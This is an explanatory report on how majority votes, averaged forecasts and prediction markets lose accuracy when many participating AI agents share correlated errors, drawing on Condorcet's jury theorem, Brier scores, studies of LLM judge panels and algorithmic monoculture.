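# Do votes, forecasts and markets still track the truth when most participants are AI agents?

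## What votes, pooled forecasts and prices need from their participants

An aggregation mechanism is a procedure that turns the judgments of many participants into one result, such as a committee vote, an averaged forecast or a price on an exchange. The result can be more accurate than most of the people who contributed to it, which is why companies, governments and newspapers use such results to predict events. Until recently, nearly all the judgments came from people or from programs that followed rules people had written. AI agents now supply some of them. An AI agent is a program that gathers information and then votes, forecasts or trades by itself. The agents in this report are usually built on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and can answer questions and carry out tasks. In May 2026, the American retail broker Robinhood announced that customers could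 connect their own AI agents to their accounts (Galanis, 2026, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*). Whether the results stay accurate as such agents multiply depends on what made them accurate before.

### One question, three procedures

Suppose five people estimate the chance that a legislature will pass a bill by the end of June. A clerk who has seen the party's private vote count says 90 percent. Three people who follow the news say 60, 60 and 55 percent. The fifth, who remembers how often such bills fail in committee, says 20 percent.

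In a vote, each of them answers yes or no. Four think passage is more likely than not, so the result is "yes", four to one. The clerk is nearly certain and the most hesitant newsreader puts the chance at 55 percent, but their votes count equally. The margin can't be read as a probability, because the vote would still be four to one if all four thought the chance was barely above half.

An averaged forecast uses the probabilities themselves. The mean of the five is 57 percent and the median (the middle one) is 60. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight (Spiro 2026, *The Oracle's Fingerprint*). One extreme forecast has little effect on a median. For the same reason, the median here would stay at 60 if the clerk went from 90 to 99.

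In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts, such as one that pays $1 if a bill passes by June 30 and nothing otherwise. They have a reason to buy if they think the chance of passage is higher than the price, and to sell if they think it is lower. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, give the usual interpretation that a price of 57 cents means a 57 percent chance, provided traders do not mind the risk.

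That reading is an approximation, because the price also depends on how much each person bets. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Prediction Markets in Theory and Practice*, work out the case of traders who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth. A trader with wealth *y* who believes the probability is *q*, and who faces a price π, then buys

*x* = *y* (*q* − π) / (π (1 − π))

contracts, where a negative number means selling. Purchases and sales balance when π equals the average belief, weighted by wealth. With equal wealth the five arrive at 57 cents. Give the clerk five times as much money as each of the others and the price is 72 cents. The economist Charles Manski had raised the awkward case, which Wolfers and Zitzewitz retell, of traders who each risk exactly $100 whatever the price. The same five would then settle at 60 cents, and in a large market of that kind a price of 67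 cents would show only that two-thirds of the traders think the chance is higher than 67 percent. For most other betting habits that Wolfers and Zitzewitz tried, the price stays close to the mean belief.

The arithmetic above holds the five beliefs fixed, but in a live market they change. When the clerk keeps buying at 57, then at 60, then at 65, the newsreaders may conclude that somebody knows something they don't and raise their own estimates. As Galanis describes information aggregation, each trade lets the other traders infer part of the private information behind it, until the price contains all of it. Voters in a secret ballot can't learn from each other's votes in this way. But trading also requires participants to reason about what other people know.

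The idea that a price can carry knowledge that most of its users lack goes back to Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. Hayek argued against central planning on the grounds that the knowledge an economy runs on is never all in one place. Much of it concerns local and temporary circumstances, such as which steamer is about to sail half empty. In his example, a new use for tin appears or a source of supply fails, and the price of tin rises. Users elsewhere buy less without needing to know the reason. The makers of substitutes see their own prices change, and the adjustment spreads although only a few people know its cause. Hayek cared more about coordination than forecasts, but economists who study prediction markets treat this argument as their starting point.

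### The four conditions

At a livestock show in Plymouth, visitors paid sixpence to guess what a fat ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed, and the best guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the cards, discarded thirteen and ranked the other 787. In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) reported a middle guess of 1,207 pounds and a dressed weight of 1,198. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked the worksheets and found small copying errors. The middle guess was actually 1,208 pounds and the ox weighed 1,197. The mean guess, which Galton gave only in a follow-up letter, was also 1,197 pounds.

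The ox contest alone proves little, but it shows the conditions a group needs to reach an accurate answer. The participants knew something relevant, their errors differed, they stood to gain from being right, and the procedure let their knowledge affect the result.

Galton and Perry-Coste disagreed from the start about how much the Plymouth crowd knew. Galton thought the average competitor was about as well equipped to judge an ox as the average voter is to judge a political issue. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, answered that the great majority were probably butchers, farmers and others whose work with cattle included judging live animals for meat. Nobody seems to have counted how many were. Either way, averaging cannot supply information that no participant has. Wolfers and Zitzewitz give the example of markets on whether weapons of mass destruction would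 be found in Iraq. The public evidence was poor, and traders were as misled as everyone else.

Averaging improves estimates when their errors offset each other. If a butcher guesses 40 pounds too high and a farmer 30 pounds too low, their average is only 5 pounds too high. If both guess too high by those amounts, the average is 35 pounds too high, and adding a thousand more people with the same habit won't help. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, defines the useful kind of diversity as weakly correlated errors, as distinct from spread among the estimates. If two forecasters both get carried away by excited headlines, one adding 10 points to the true chance and the other 30, their estimates are far apart but their errors rise and fall together, so pooling doesn't cancel them. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, show that a crowd improves most on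 its members when their judgments are as negatively correlated as possible, much as an investor wants some assets that do well when the others do badly. A weaker forecaster with unusual errors can therefore help a group more than a stronger one who makes the same errors as everyone else.

Rewards give participants a reason to state what they really think (Galton credited the sixpenny fee with keeping out practical jokers), and they pay for research. The size of the reward depends on details unrelated to the subject of the question, such as how long it takes to resolve. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) considers a contract that trades at 50 cents when the true chance is 60 percent. Correcting the price earns an expected 10 cents whether the answer comes tomorrow or in five years, but in five years the same money could have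 earned more elsewhere. A market on a bill due in June therefore pays for research better than a market on a treaty due in 2031.

People who bet money can still share a mistake, though. In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation* (Simmons, Nelson and colleagues, 2011), fans of American football wagered more than $20,000 over a season against point spreads, the handicaps that bookmakers use to even out a game. The researchers set the spreads so that favorites were a bad bet. The fans kept choosing favorites, even when they knew this, and their bias grew as the season went on. When they instead estimated how many points a team would win by, the bias disappeared.

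That last result is also an example of the fourth condition, the procedure. If the organizers at Plymouth had asked whether the ox would weigh more or less than 1,200 pounds, the majority would have wrongly answered "more". Just over half the guesses were 1,208 or higher, even though their mean was exactly right. Markets can fail to gather information because too few people trade. Wolfers and Zitzewitz report that contracts on the next Supreme Court retirement drew very little trade despite interest in the subject; when a few insiders know far more than everyone else, partly informed people stay away and the insiders have nobody to bet with. Some prediction markets avoid this with an automated counterparty that always accepts a trade, at a price set by a formula such as the logarithmic market scoring rule.

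### Measuring accuracy

For votes, the natural measure of accuracy is the share of questions that the majority answers correctly. Condorcet's jury theorem, the classic mathematical argument for majority rule, uses this measure. It assumes that each question has a correct answer, so a vote can track the truth about whether a bill will pass, but not necessarily about whether it should.

Probability forecasts need a finer standard of accuracy, called calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise at every other level. Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulates 85 rain forecasts this way. When the forecast chance was 80 percent or more, it rained only about half the time, so the forecasters were overconfident.

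Calibration alone is a weak test. In a place where it rains on three days in ten, someone who announces "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. The score that Brier proposed in the same article also credits forecasters for telling the days apart. In the form now common for yes/no questions, the Brier score is

(*p* − *o*)²

averaged over all questions, where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a permanent forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25. (Brier's own version added the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every number.) If the bill passes, the group's mean forecast of 57 percent scores (0.57 − 1)², or about 0.185. The clerk scores 0.01 and the pessimist 0.64.

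Exaggerating a forecast worsens its expected score under this rule. For someone who believes the chance is *q* and announces *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*. A newsreader who believes the chance is 60 percent expects to score 0.24 by announcing 60 percent and 0.40 by announcing 100 percent.

The five forecasts also show how easily a crowd can count as "wiser than its members." If the bill passes, the individual scores average about 0.235, and the pooled forecast's 0.185 is better. If the bill fails, the pooled forecast is again better, at 0.325 against 0.375. It can never score worse than the individual average, because the square of an average error is never larger than the average of the squared errors. Davis-Stober and colleagues generalize this comparison. They call a crowd wise if its weighted average has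 an expected squared error no larger than that of a member drawn at random, where the draw may favor the more skilled. When they reanalyzed the football data, the crowd met this definition, although it was not particularly accurate. A group of AI agents could also meet it and still be badly wrong, so absolute scores matter more here than the comparison with a typical member.

Share prices are never settled against a yes-or-no outcome, so the corresponding measure is price informativeness, which is how much the price reveals about the later outcome or the true value of what people are trading. For instance, researchers can test how well differences between companies' share prices today predict differences in their earnings some years later. Bond, Edmans and Goldstein argue in *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* for a more demanding standard, under which a price is efficient to the extent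 that it contains information useful for real decisions, such as whether to build a factory. A price that forecasts profits very well might still fail this standard if the company's managers already know everything it reveals.

### Fast prices and informative prices

In July 2003 a betting exchange offered a contract on whether John Poindexter, who ran a controversial Pentagon research program, would be out of his job by the end of August. It traded at around 40. On July 31 reports began to cite insiders who expected him to resign, and within minutes the price was near 80, hours before the news was widely known. Wolfers and Zitzewitz use this example to show what markets can do. The speed is impressive, but the market was reacting to reports that somebody had already published.

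A price can also reveal information that nobody has published. Suppose an analyst spends a week telephoning forty legislators about the June bill and then buys, and the price drifts up from 57 to 70. Anyone who looks at the price learns something that was available nowhere else. A program that buys one second after a newspaper prints the party's count also moves the price to 70, but the price would have got there a minute later without it. Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, describes a tension in which success at incorporating information into prices can reduce the reward for acquiring it.

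Markets can also respond quickly to false information. On the afternoon of the 2004 American presidential election, leaked exit polls pointed to a victory for John Kerry, and the price of George W. Bush's re-election contract began to move at once. The polls were wrong, and the price reversed sharply as the votes were counted. The magazine Asterisk (2026) argues that the economic markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, mostly give readers familiar forecasts with quicker updates. Much of the money in those markets is bet on American interest rates, which futures traders and professional economists already forecast.

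### Three kinds of automated participant

Most of the evidence on automated trading comes from programs that follow fixed rules written by people, such as buying in one market and selling in another when two prices drift apart. *Tick Size Tolls* (2018) uses Weller's definition of algorithmic trading as any computer-assisted trading with very short delays. A program can meet that definition without estimating what a company is worth. High-frequency trading is the extreme case, with very fast orders and very short holding periods.

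Other programs learn by trial and error, which computer scientists call reinforcement learning. Such a program places orders, records the profit and then places more of the kinds that made money. Nobody writes its strategy, and it may settle on one that its owner did not foresee. It typically starts with no knowledge of the world outside its market, so its errors come from its own trading history and from the other traders in that market.

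An LLM agent has learned a great deal from text. Before making any trades, it can read a bill, look up how similar bills fared and estimate the probability that it will pass. It can also vote or enter a forecasting tournament, which an order-matching program cannot. Its mistakes are more likely to come from its training text and its developer's tuning, both of which many other agents share.

These differences limit how far evidence about one kind of participant applies to another. A study of stock exchanges in 2012 provides evidence about fast rule-followers, but it applies to LLM agents only where the mechanism, such as who pays for research, does not depend on how the program reaches its decision. The kinds also overlap, since an LLM can write a fixed trading rule and leave it running, and developers use reinforcement learning to train LLMs.

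### What similar agents could change

AI agents most obviously threaten the second condition. If thousands of agents run on a few models that tend to miss the same things, their forecasts may contain little more information than a few forecasts would. Spiro calls the human version of this "epistemic monoculture", in which people consult the same AI systems before making up their minds and their errors become correlated. The size of the threat depends heavily on how strongly the errors of different models are correlated, which researchers can measure.

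Participants should know more, at least about what is written down. An agent can read every committee transcript, which none of the five people will, and can do the same for questions that attract no crowd. Kalshi's early weekly markets on COVID-19 averaged about $8,000 in trades, according to Asterisk, and a contract on German case numbers was priced at 3 percent shortly before the Omicron variant made it pay out. Tireless agents that cost little to run might have helped in such markets. They would have more trouble learning what Hayek's shipper knows about half-empty steamers, since it may never be written down. An agent would have to get it from the shipper.

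AI agents could strengthen or weaken the rewards for being right. An agent that keeps making bad trades loses its owner's money until the account is empty, but an agent that answers a free poll loses no money when it is wrong. Agents also make research cheaper, but research is profitable only until the price reflects its results. Wolfers and Zitzewitz summarize Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz's classic argument that if prices reflected all information, nobody would have a reason to gather any, so some mispricing has to remain to reward those who do. If a thousand agents find the same filing in the same minute, there may be very little profit for them to share.

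Agents can state exact probabilities and keep them current, which suits averaged forecasts well. Markets are trickier because traders have to interpret one another's orders. If five strangers research a bill separately and all bet that it will pass, their purchases are good evidence that it will. But if the buyers are copies of one model that read the same article, their five purchases are about as informative as one, and a trader cannot tell from the price alone which case it is.

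## How shared errors limit majority votes and averages

It is easiest to measure how much copied judgments reduce accuracy in votes and averages, because participants don't have to interpret one another's trades, as they would in a market. The calculation takes a few lines of arithmetic and starts with the case in which nobody copies anyone else.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet showed that a jury can be far more reliable than its jurors. His theorem assumes an odd number of voters and two options, one of them correct. It also assumes that every voter is right with the same probability *p*, which is above one half, and that the voters err independently. Under these assumptions, the probability of a correct majority rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty (Karge, 2026, *Bridging Dependence*).

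When voters err independently and each is right with probability *p*, the share of correct votes in a large group settles close to *p*. If *p* is 60 percent, the majority is wrong only when that share comes out at least ten points too low, which almost never happens in a large group. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) gives the standard upper bound on the probability of a wrong majority among *N* voters, exp(−2*N*(*p* − ½)²). For 1,001 voters who are each right 60 percent of the time, the bound is about two in a billion. By the same reasoning, if each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority in a large group is almost sure to be wrong.

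### What correlation does to the arithmetic

Now let the voters share some of their errors. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A single vote has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and if any two votes have correlation ρ, their covariance is ρ*p*(1 − *p*). The variance of the number of correct votes is the sum of *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the share of correct votes:

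*p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) / *N*

As voters join, this shrinks toward *p*(1 − *p*)ρ, so it approaches zero only if ρ is zero.

A group of *M* independent voters has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*M*. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for *M* gives the effective number of participants:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

The equivalent number of independent votes never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6 independent ones, and at 0.1 a thousand votes are worth just under ten. The formula comes from survey statistics, where people in the same household tend to give similar answers, so interviewing all of them adds less information than interviewing strangers. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) apply it to repeated answers from an AI model and calculate that, at a correlation of 0.1, the tenth answer adds about a quarter of an independent one and the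 hundredth adds less than a hundredth. The formula also holds when some pairs are more correlated than others, if ρ is the average over all pairs.

### An election with 101 voters

Suppose 101 people vote on a yes/no question, each is right 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right about 98 percent of the time.

Suppose AI agents that are each right 80 percent of the time replace all 101 voters. On 70 percent of questions, the agents are all right or all wrong together. On the other 30 percent, they err independently. The correlation between any two agents is then 0.7, which makes the 101 agents equivalent to 1.4 independent voters. The majority is right 80 percent of the time on the first group of questions and almost always right on the second, so overall it is right 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 = 86 percent of the time. The majority's error rate rises from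 2 percent to 14 percent, even though each agent is 20 points more accurate than the voter it replaced.

The agents' agreement also makes the result look more trustworthy than it is. They vote unanimously on at least 70 percent of questions, and about one unanimous vote in five is wrong. Independent voters of the same accuracy would almost never all agree. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates how often independent advisers should disagree. If twenty of them are each right 90 percent of the time, their majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers vote against it on about 61 percent of questions. A large panel that hardly ever splits is therefore either answering easy questions or making the same errors.

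AI agents can also decide the result without being a majority. In the same hypothetical electorate of 101, some people now hand their vote to one AI model, so these votes are always identical, and the model is right 80 percent of the time. The others still vote independently and are each right 60 percent of the time.

| Votes in the AI bloc | How often the people outvote a wrong bloc | How often the majority is right |
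|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 98% |
| 10 | 81% | 96% |
| 20 | 33% | 87% |
| 30 | 3% | 81% |

With a bloc of 30, the other 71 people favor the right answer by about 43 to 28 on average. If the bloc is wrong, its 30 votes outweigh that lead of about 14. With a bloc this large, the electorate is barely more accurate than the model alone, although people outside the bloc cast 70 percent of the votes. Joining the bloc nevertheless made each member's own vote more accurate.

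### When better voters make up for it

The example so far is somewhat unfair to the AI agents because it compares them with an ideal crowd of 101 independent people. If the agents became more accurate but kept their correlation of 0.7, they would outperform that crowd once each agent was right more than about 97 percent of the time. That accuracy is easy to reach in simple arithmetic but difficult in hard forecasts.

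The threshold falls if people share errors too, as they do. If the 101 people are all right or all wrong together on a tenth of the questions, their majority is right 94 percent of the time, and AI agents have to be right only about 92 percent of the time to beat it. The threshold is also lower for smaller groups. Fifteen independent people who are each right 60 percent of the time produce a correct majority 79 percent of the time, so a single AI agent that is right 80 percent of the time does slightly better. Replacing people with AI agents could therefore reduce accuracy most in large, diverse electorates.

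*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports a practical example of this trade-off from a mathematics competition for AI systems. Giving the voters different problem-solving strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, was meant to make their errors less alike. It did not improve the results, and the capability of the underlying model mattered much more.

### The same correlation can do different damage

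The 86 percent figure depends on the pattern of the agents' shared errors, which ρ alone does not determine. Karge analyzes an older model in which each voter independently copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise uses their own judgment. If the leader is as accurate as the voters, the correlation between two votes is π², so a correlation of 0.7 means that each voter copies the leader about 84 percent of the time. In a large electorate, the majority will then reproduce the leader's answer. If the leader and each voter are right 80 percent of the time, the majority is too, which is six percentage points below the shared-draw version.

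At low correlations the order reverses, and copying a leader does less harm than a shared draw. If the same voters copy the leader less than 37.5 percent of the time (a correlation below 0.14), most of them vote correctly even when the leader is wrong, and the majority of a large enough group is almost always right. With a shared draw at a correlation of 0.14, the majority is right at most about 97 percent of the time, however many voters there are. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that the majority of a large group still finds the truth if shared influences never make the voters more likely to be wrong than right, in which case correlation only increases the number of voters needed.

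A measured ρ does at least limit how much voting can change accuracy. For yes/no questions, Fortuna and Bertalanič show that the accuracy of a very large vote is within 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − ρ) of a single voter's accuracy, *p*. For voters who are right 80 percent of the time and have a correlation of 0.7, the limit is 9.6 percentage points, so the vote could be slightly more or less accurate than one voter.

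### Averages

Averaged forecasts follow an exact accounting rule from Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. If the forecasts *pᵢ* have mean *m* and the outcome is *o*, then

(*m* − *o*)² = average of (*pᵢ* − *o*)² − average of (*pᵢ* − *m*)²

In words, the squared error of the average equals the members' mean squared error minus their disagreement. This follows from writing each error *pᵢ* − *o* as (*pᵢ* − *m*) + (*m* − *o*), squaring it and averaging over the members. The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean sum to zero.

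The disagreement among the five forecasts of whether the bill would pass (90, 60, 60, 55 and 20 percent) is about 0.05, which exactly equals the improvement from pooling over the members' average Brier score, whether the bill passed or failed. The disagreement term doesn't include the outcome, so one can calculate the gain before the vote. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends the rule to many other ways of scoring errors.

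Averaging a thousand copies of one forecast gains nothing, because the copies don't disagree. But more disagreement doesn't always improve the average. If an agent adds random numbers to its forecasts, disagreement increases, but so does the members' mean error. The rule also compares the average only with a typical member, which may itself be inaccurate.

Real models seem to gain very little from averaging their own answers. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), Fortuna and Bertalanič analyzed 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They measured errors in powers of ten. If each model's errors had been independent and centered on the right answer, averaging thirty of its answers would have removed about three-quarters of the error. For the median model,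 averaging removed only 1.7 percent. Thirty answers from one model were worth about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models would be worth about 1.65.

The thirty answers did not influence each other, but each model repeated its own typical error on each question with small variations. For example, all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6 percent compared with averaging each model's own answers, but no mixture improved on the most accurate model. The models were all fairly small, so the size of the remaining error is weak evidence about the leading systems. However, averaging would leave an error for any model whose answers cluster around the wrong number.

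### Many samples from one model

Something similar happens in votes, where more voters can make the result worse. LLMs usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Developers often ask several times and take the most common answer, a method known as self-consistency.

Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly 35 percent of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 45 percent of the time and gives another wrong answer 20 percent of the time. If it answers a thousand times and the most common answer is chosen, the first wrong answer is almost certain to win, with a probability of at least 98 percent according to a bound in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026). Repeated attempts can show which answer the model favors but not whether that answer is true. The same limit applies to a vote among agents that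 all run on one model with the same instructions and information.

Bay and Yearick measured this limit on 500 competition mathematics problems that a small model had attempted 256 times each. At least one attempt was right on 88 percent of the problems, but the most common answer was right on only 45 percent. The vote's accuracy had stopped improving by about the 64th attempt. On many of the problems where the most common answer was right, it had less than half the votes and won because the wrong answers were scattered. On a yes/no question, all the wrong votes go to the same option, so the correct answer needs more than half the votes to win.

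Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions, with 64 attempts at each. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57 percent of the questions for one model and 66 percent for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34 to 37 percent and from 27 to 31 percent, because accuracy rose a lot on a few questions. These were weak models on very hard questions, where one would expect the winning answer to be wrong most often.

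### How alike different models are

Using models from several companies reduces shared errors less than one might hope. In the largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 LLMs and measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford, the average was 60 percent, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33 percent. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, it was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

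Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after accounting for company and architecture. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong option on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found, using a different measure, that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase.

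The 60 percent figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The formula for the effective number uses ρ, which measures whether models tend to be wrong on the same questions, so the 60 percent can't be used there. Some of the agreement may come from the questions. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong answers are closer to being right than others, and that better models may prefer them for that reason.

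Newer measurements do give ρ, the average correlation between models' errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, June 2026) tested 15 models from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found a ρ of 0.46 on a mixture of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. By the formula above, the 15 models were equivalent to 2.0 independent models on the easier tests and 2.4 on the harder one. Errors were only slightly less correlated between models from different companies than between models from the same company (0.46 against 0.53 on the easier tests, and 0.38 against 0.40 on the harder one).

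Chen then expanded the analysis to 67 models and found that all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. No vote among their answers can get those problems right. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on only about 2 percent. Chen proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often everybody fails at once. To see why, suppose three voters are each wrong half the time. In one arrangement the number of wrong votes is always odd, and in the other it is always even, with every permitted combination equally likely. Any two voters are independent in both arrangements, yet the majority is wrong a quarter of the time in the first and three-quarters of the time in the second.

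In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a benchmark from October 2026, at least one of 15 models had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 percent. The best single model was right on 90.5 percent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) use "confabulation consensus" for cases in which agents with a common bias outvote a minority that reasoned correctly.

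Errors overlap much less on some tasks. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined translations by four models from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. Of 150 passages with at least one major error, 132 were badly mistranslated by only one model. The researchers judged only translations that already looked unusual, which probably made errors appear less shared than they were. Still, a sentence can be mistranslated in many more ways than a multiple-choice question can be answered wrongly.

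### The limit for very large groups

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculate what happens as a committee of correlated agents grows without limit. In their model, each agent's judgment of a case combines a component common to all agents with a component of its own, and the agent errs if the sum falls on the wrong side of a threshold. In a huge committee the individual components cancel out and the common one remains. The majority is then wrong with probability

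Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between the underlying judgments. This ρ is usually higher than the correlation between right and wrong votes, so the two kinds of figure are not comparable. (For Chen's 67 models on the mathematics problems they were 0.78 and 0.53.)

Li and Hai estimated the correlations from 174,384 votes by 28 models on whether to accept factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs and answers that might be common misconceptions. Repeated votes by one model had a median correlation of almost exactly 1. Votes by openly available models from different families had an average correlation of just under 0.6. At 0.6, an infinitely large committee of agents that are each right 80 percent of the time would still be wrong about 14 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for one agent. The correlations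 varied widely between pairs, and over most of their range the committee's error would be between 4 and 18 percent.

A better way of counting the votes wouldn't remove this limit. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) derive the same expression for the best possible rule that uses only the answers, assuming that all models are equally accurate and equally correlated. They also prove that choosing the most accurate models for a committee is best if errors are independent, but it may not be if errors are correlated. On one medical question in their tests, a varied group averaging 72 percent accuracy found the right answer, while a group averaging 81 percent missed it because nearly all its members were GPT models that made the same error.

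### Why models make the same mistakes

Companies train their models on much the same text from the internet. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that models can reproduce errors in their training text. Spiro found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between three models' forecasting errors, and suggests that similar architectures and similar training on human preferences may also be causes. Neither study separates the causes experimentally.

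Models can share quite mundane habits. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six questions on which four models all gave the same answer and were marked wrong. Two of those answers were right, but the automatic grader rejected their format. In one of the four real errors, every model gave the energy of a reaction per mole, as chemists usually do, when the expected answer was per gram.

The questions are another possible source of shared error. A misleading question misleads people as well as models, and a mistake in the answer key marks every correct answer wrong. In the study of Fermi questions, Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5 percent of the reference answers as possibly mistaken, but removing them hardly changed the models' common error. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) likewise attributes only a small part of the shortfall in a panel of AI judges to shared difficulty. Adding people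 to an electorate of models won't help much if the models fail because a question is hard for everybody, but if they fail because they learned from the same text, people who know something from elsewhere improve the result far more than you would expect from their number.

### Many institutions, one algorithm

The voters who joined the AI bloc improved their own accuracy but made the electorate less accurate as a whole. Economists and computer scientists have studied a similar conflict under the name "algorithmic monoculture", which means that many institutions rely on one algorithm. The founding paper, *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), models firms that rank the same job candidates and take turns hiring. A shared algorithm may rank candidates more accurately than any firm's own staff, so each firm has a reason to adopt it. But if they all adopt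 it, the second firm to choose takes the next name on the same list, when a separate assessment might have caught the list's mistakes. The firms can end up with worse hires overall than if each had used its own less accurate judgment.

Kim and colleagues tested this idea in simulated job markets with real résumés. As the theory predicts, firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen LLM. They did best when they used the latest models from five companies. These models were more alike than a random selection, but also more accurate. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the favored candidates could choose among many offers.

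Some later work gives less reason for concern. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market with shared advice. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that all employers will reject the same people. Those arguments are about how jobs are distributed and how well off the participants are. Votes and averaged forecasts have the narrower purpose of being right, and shared errors still make them less accurate unless the common model is accurate enough to make up for the loss.

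## Ballots, ratings and review panels with AI participants

Developers already regularly use votes by AI models to grade other AI models. A company comparing two versions of a chatbot may ask several LLMs which version's answers are better and go with the majority, hoping the judges will correct each other's mistakes. When the test questions have known answers, researchers can check how often the majority is right.

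### Panels of AI judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* describes a panel of nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the option that most of 100 people had chosen. The panel's most common answer was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones by the effective-number formula. On two similar sets of questions, the panel's vote was 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points less accurate than the best model.

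All nine judges were wrong on 5.1 percent of the pairs, and 9.1 percent of their unanimous verdicts were wrong. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02 percent. A company that sends only split decisions to a human reviewer would miss all of these unanimous mistakes.

The obvious fixes did little to improve the panel's score. Weighting each judge by its measured accuracy raised it to 72.2 percent. Telling the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 69.2 percent and made their errors more alike. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone improved the result.

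Ten people drawn from the original 100 were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, depending on the questions. This comparison somewhat favors the people, because the answer key was their own majority opinion. But the AI panel did no better on a test with a fixed answer key, which involved picking the better of two chatbot replies. There it was equivalent to 2.0 independent judges and scored 92.7 percent, compared with 95.5 percent for the best judge.

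On the test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, four of the 15 models scored higher than the majority vote. But the average model scored only about 75 percent, so the vote was roughly ten points better than a model picked at random. Whether voting helped depends on whether the organizer could have known in advance which model was best, which usually requires testing the models on questions with known answers.

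For 98.4 percent of the legal questions, at least one model was right, but random guessing would produce about the same figure. Each question had four options, so if 15 models all guessed at random, at least one would be right about 98.7 percent of the time.

Combining models worked better in *Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, 2026), where three small models estimated people's weights, the weights of objects and the prices of products from photographs. The median of their estimates was closer to the truth than 68 percent of individual guesses. Individual models sometimes did better than the median, but none was best at every task.

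The errors in that experiment partly offset each other. In one example, two models guessed a person's weight too low and the third guessed too high, so the median was closer to the truth than any single guess. On the law test, models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option, and weak models had as many votes as strong ones. Replacing the weak models may not solve the problem, because accurate models tend to agree and fail together, as *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) notes.

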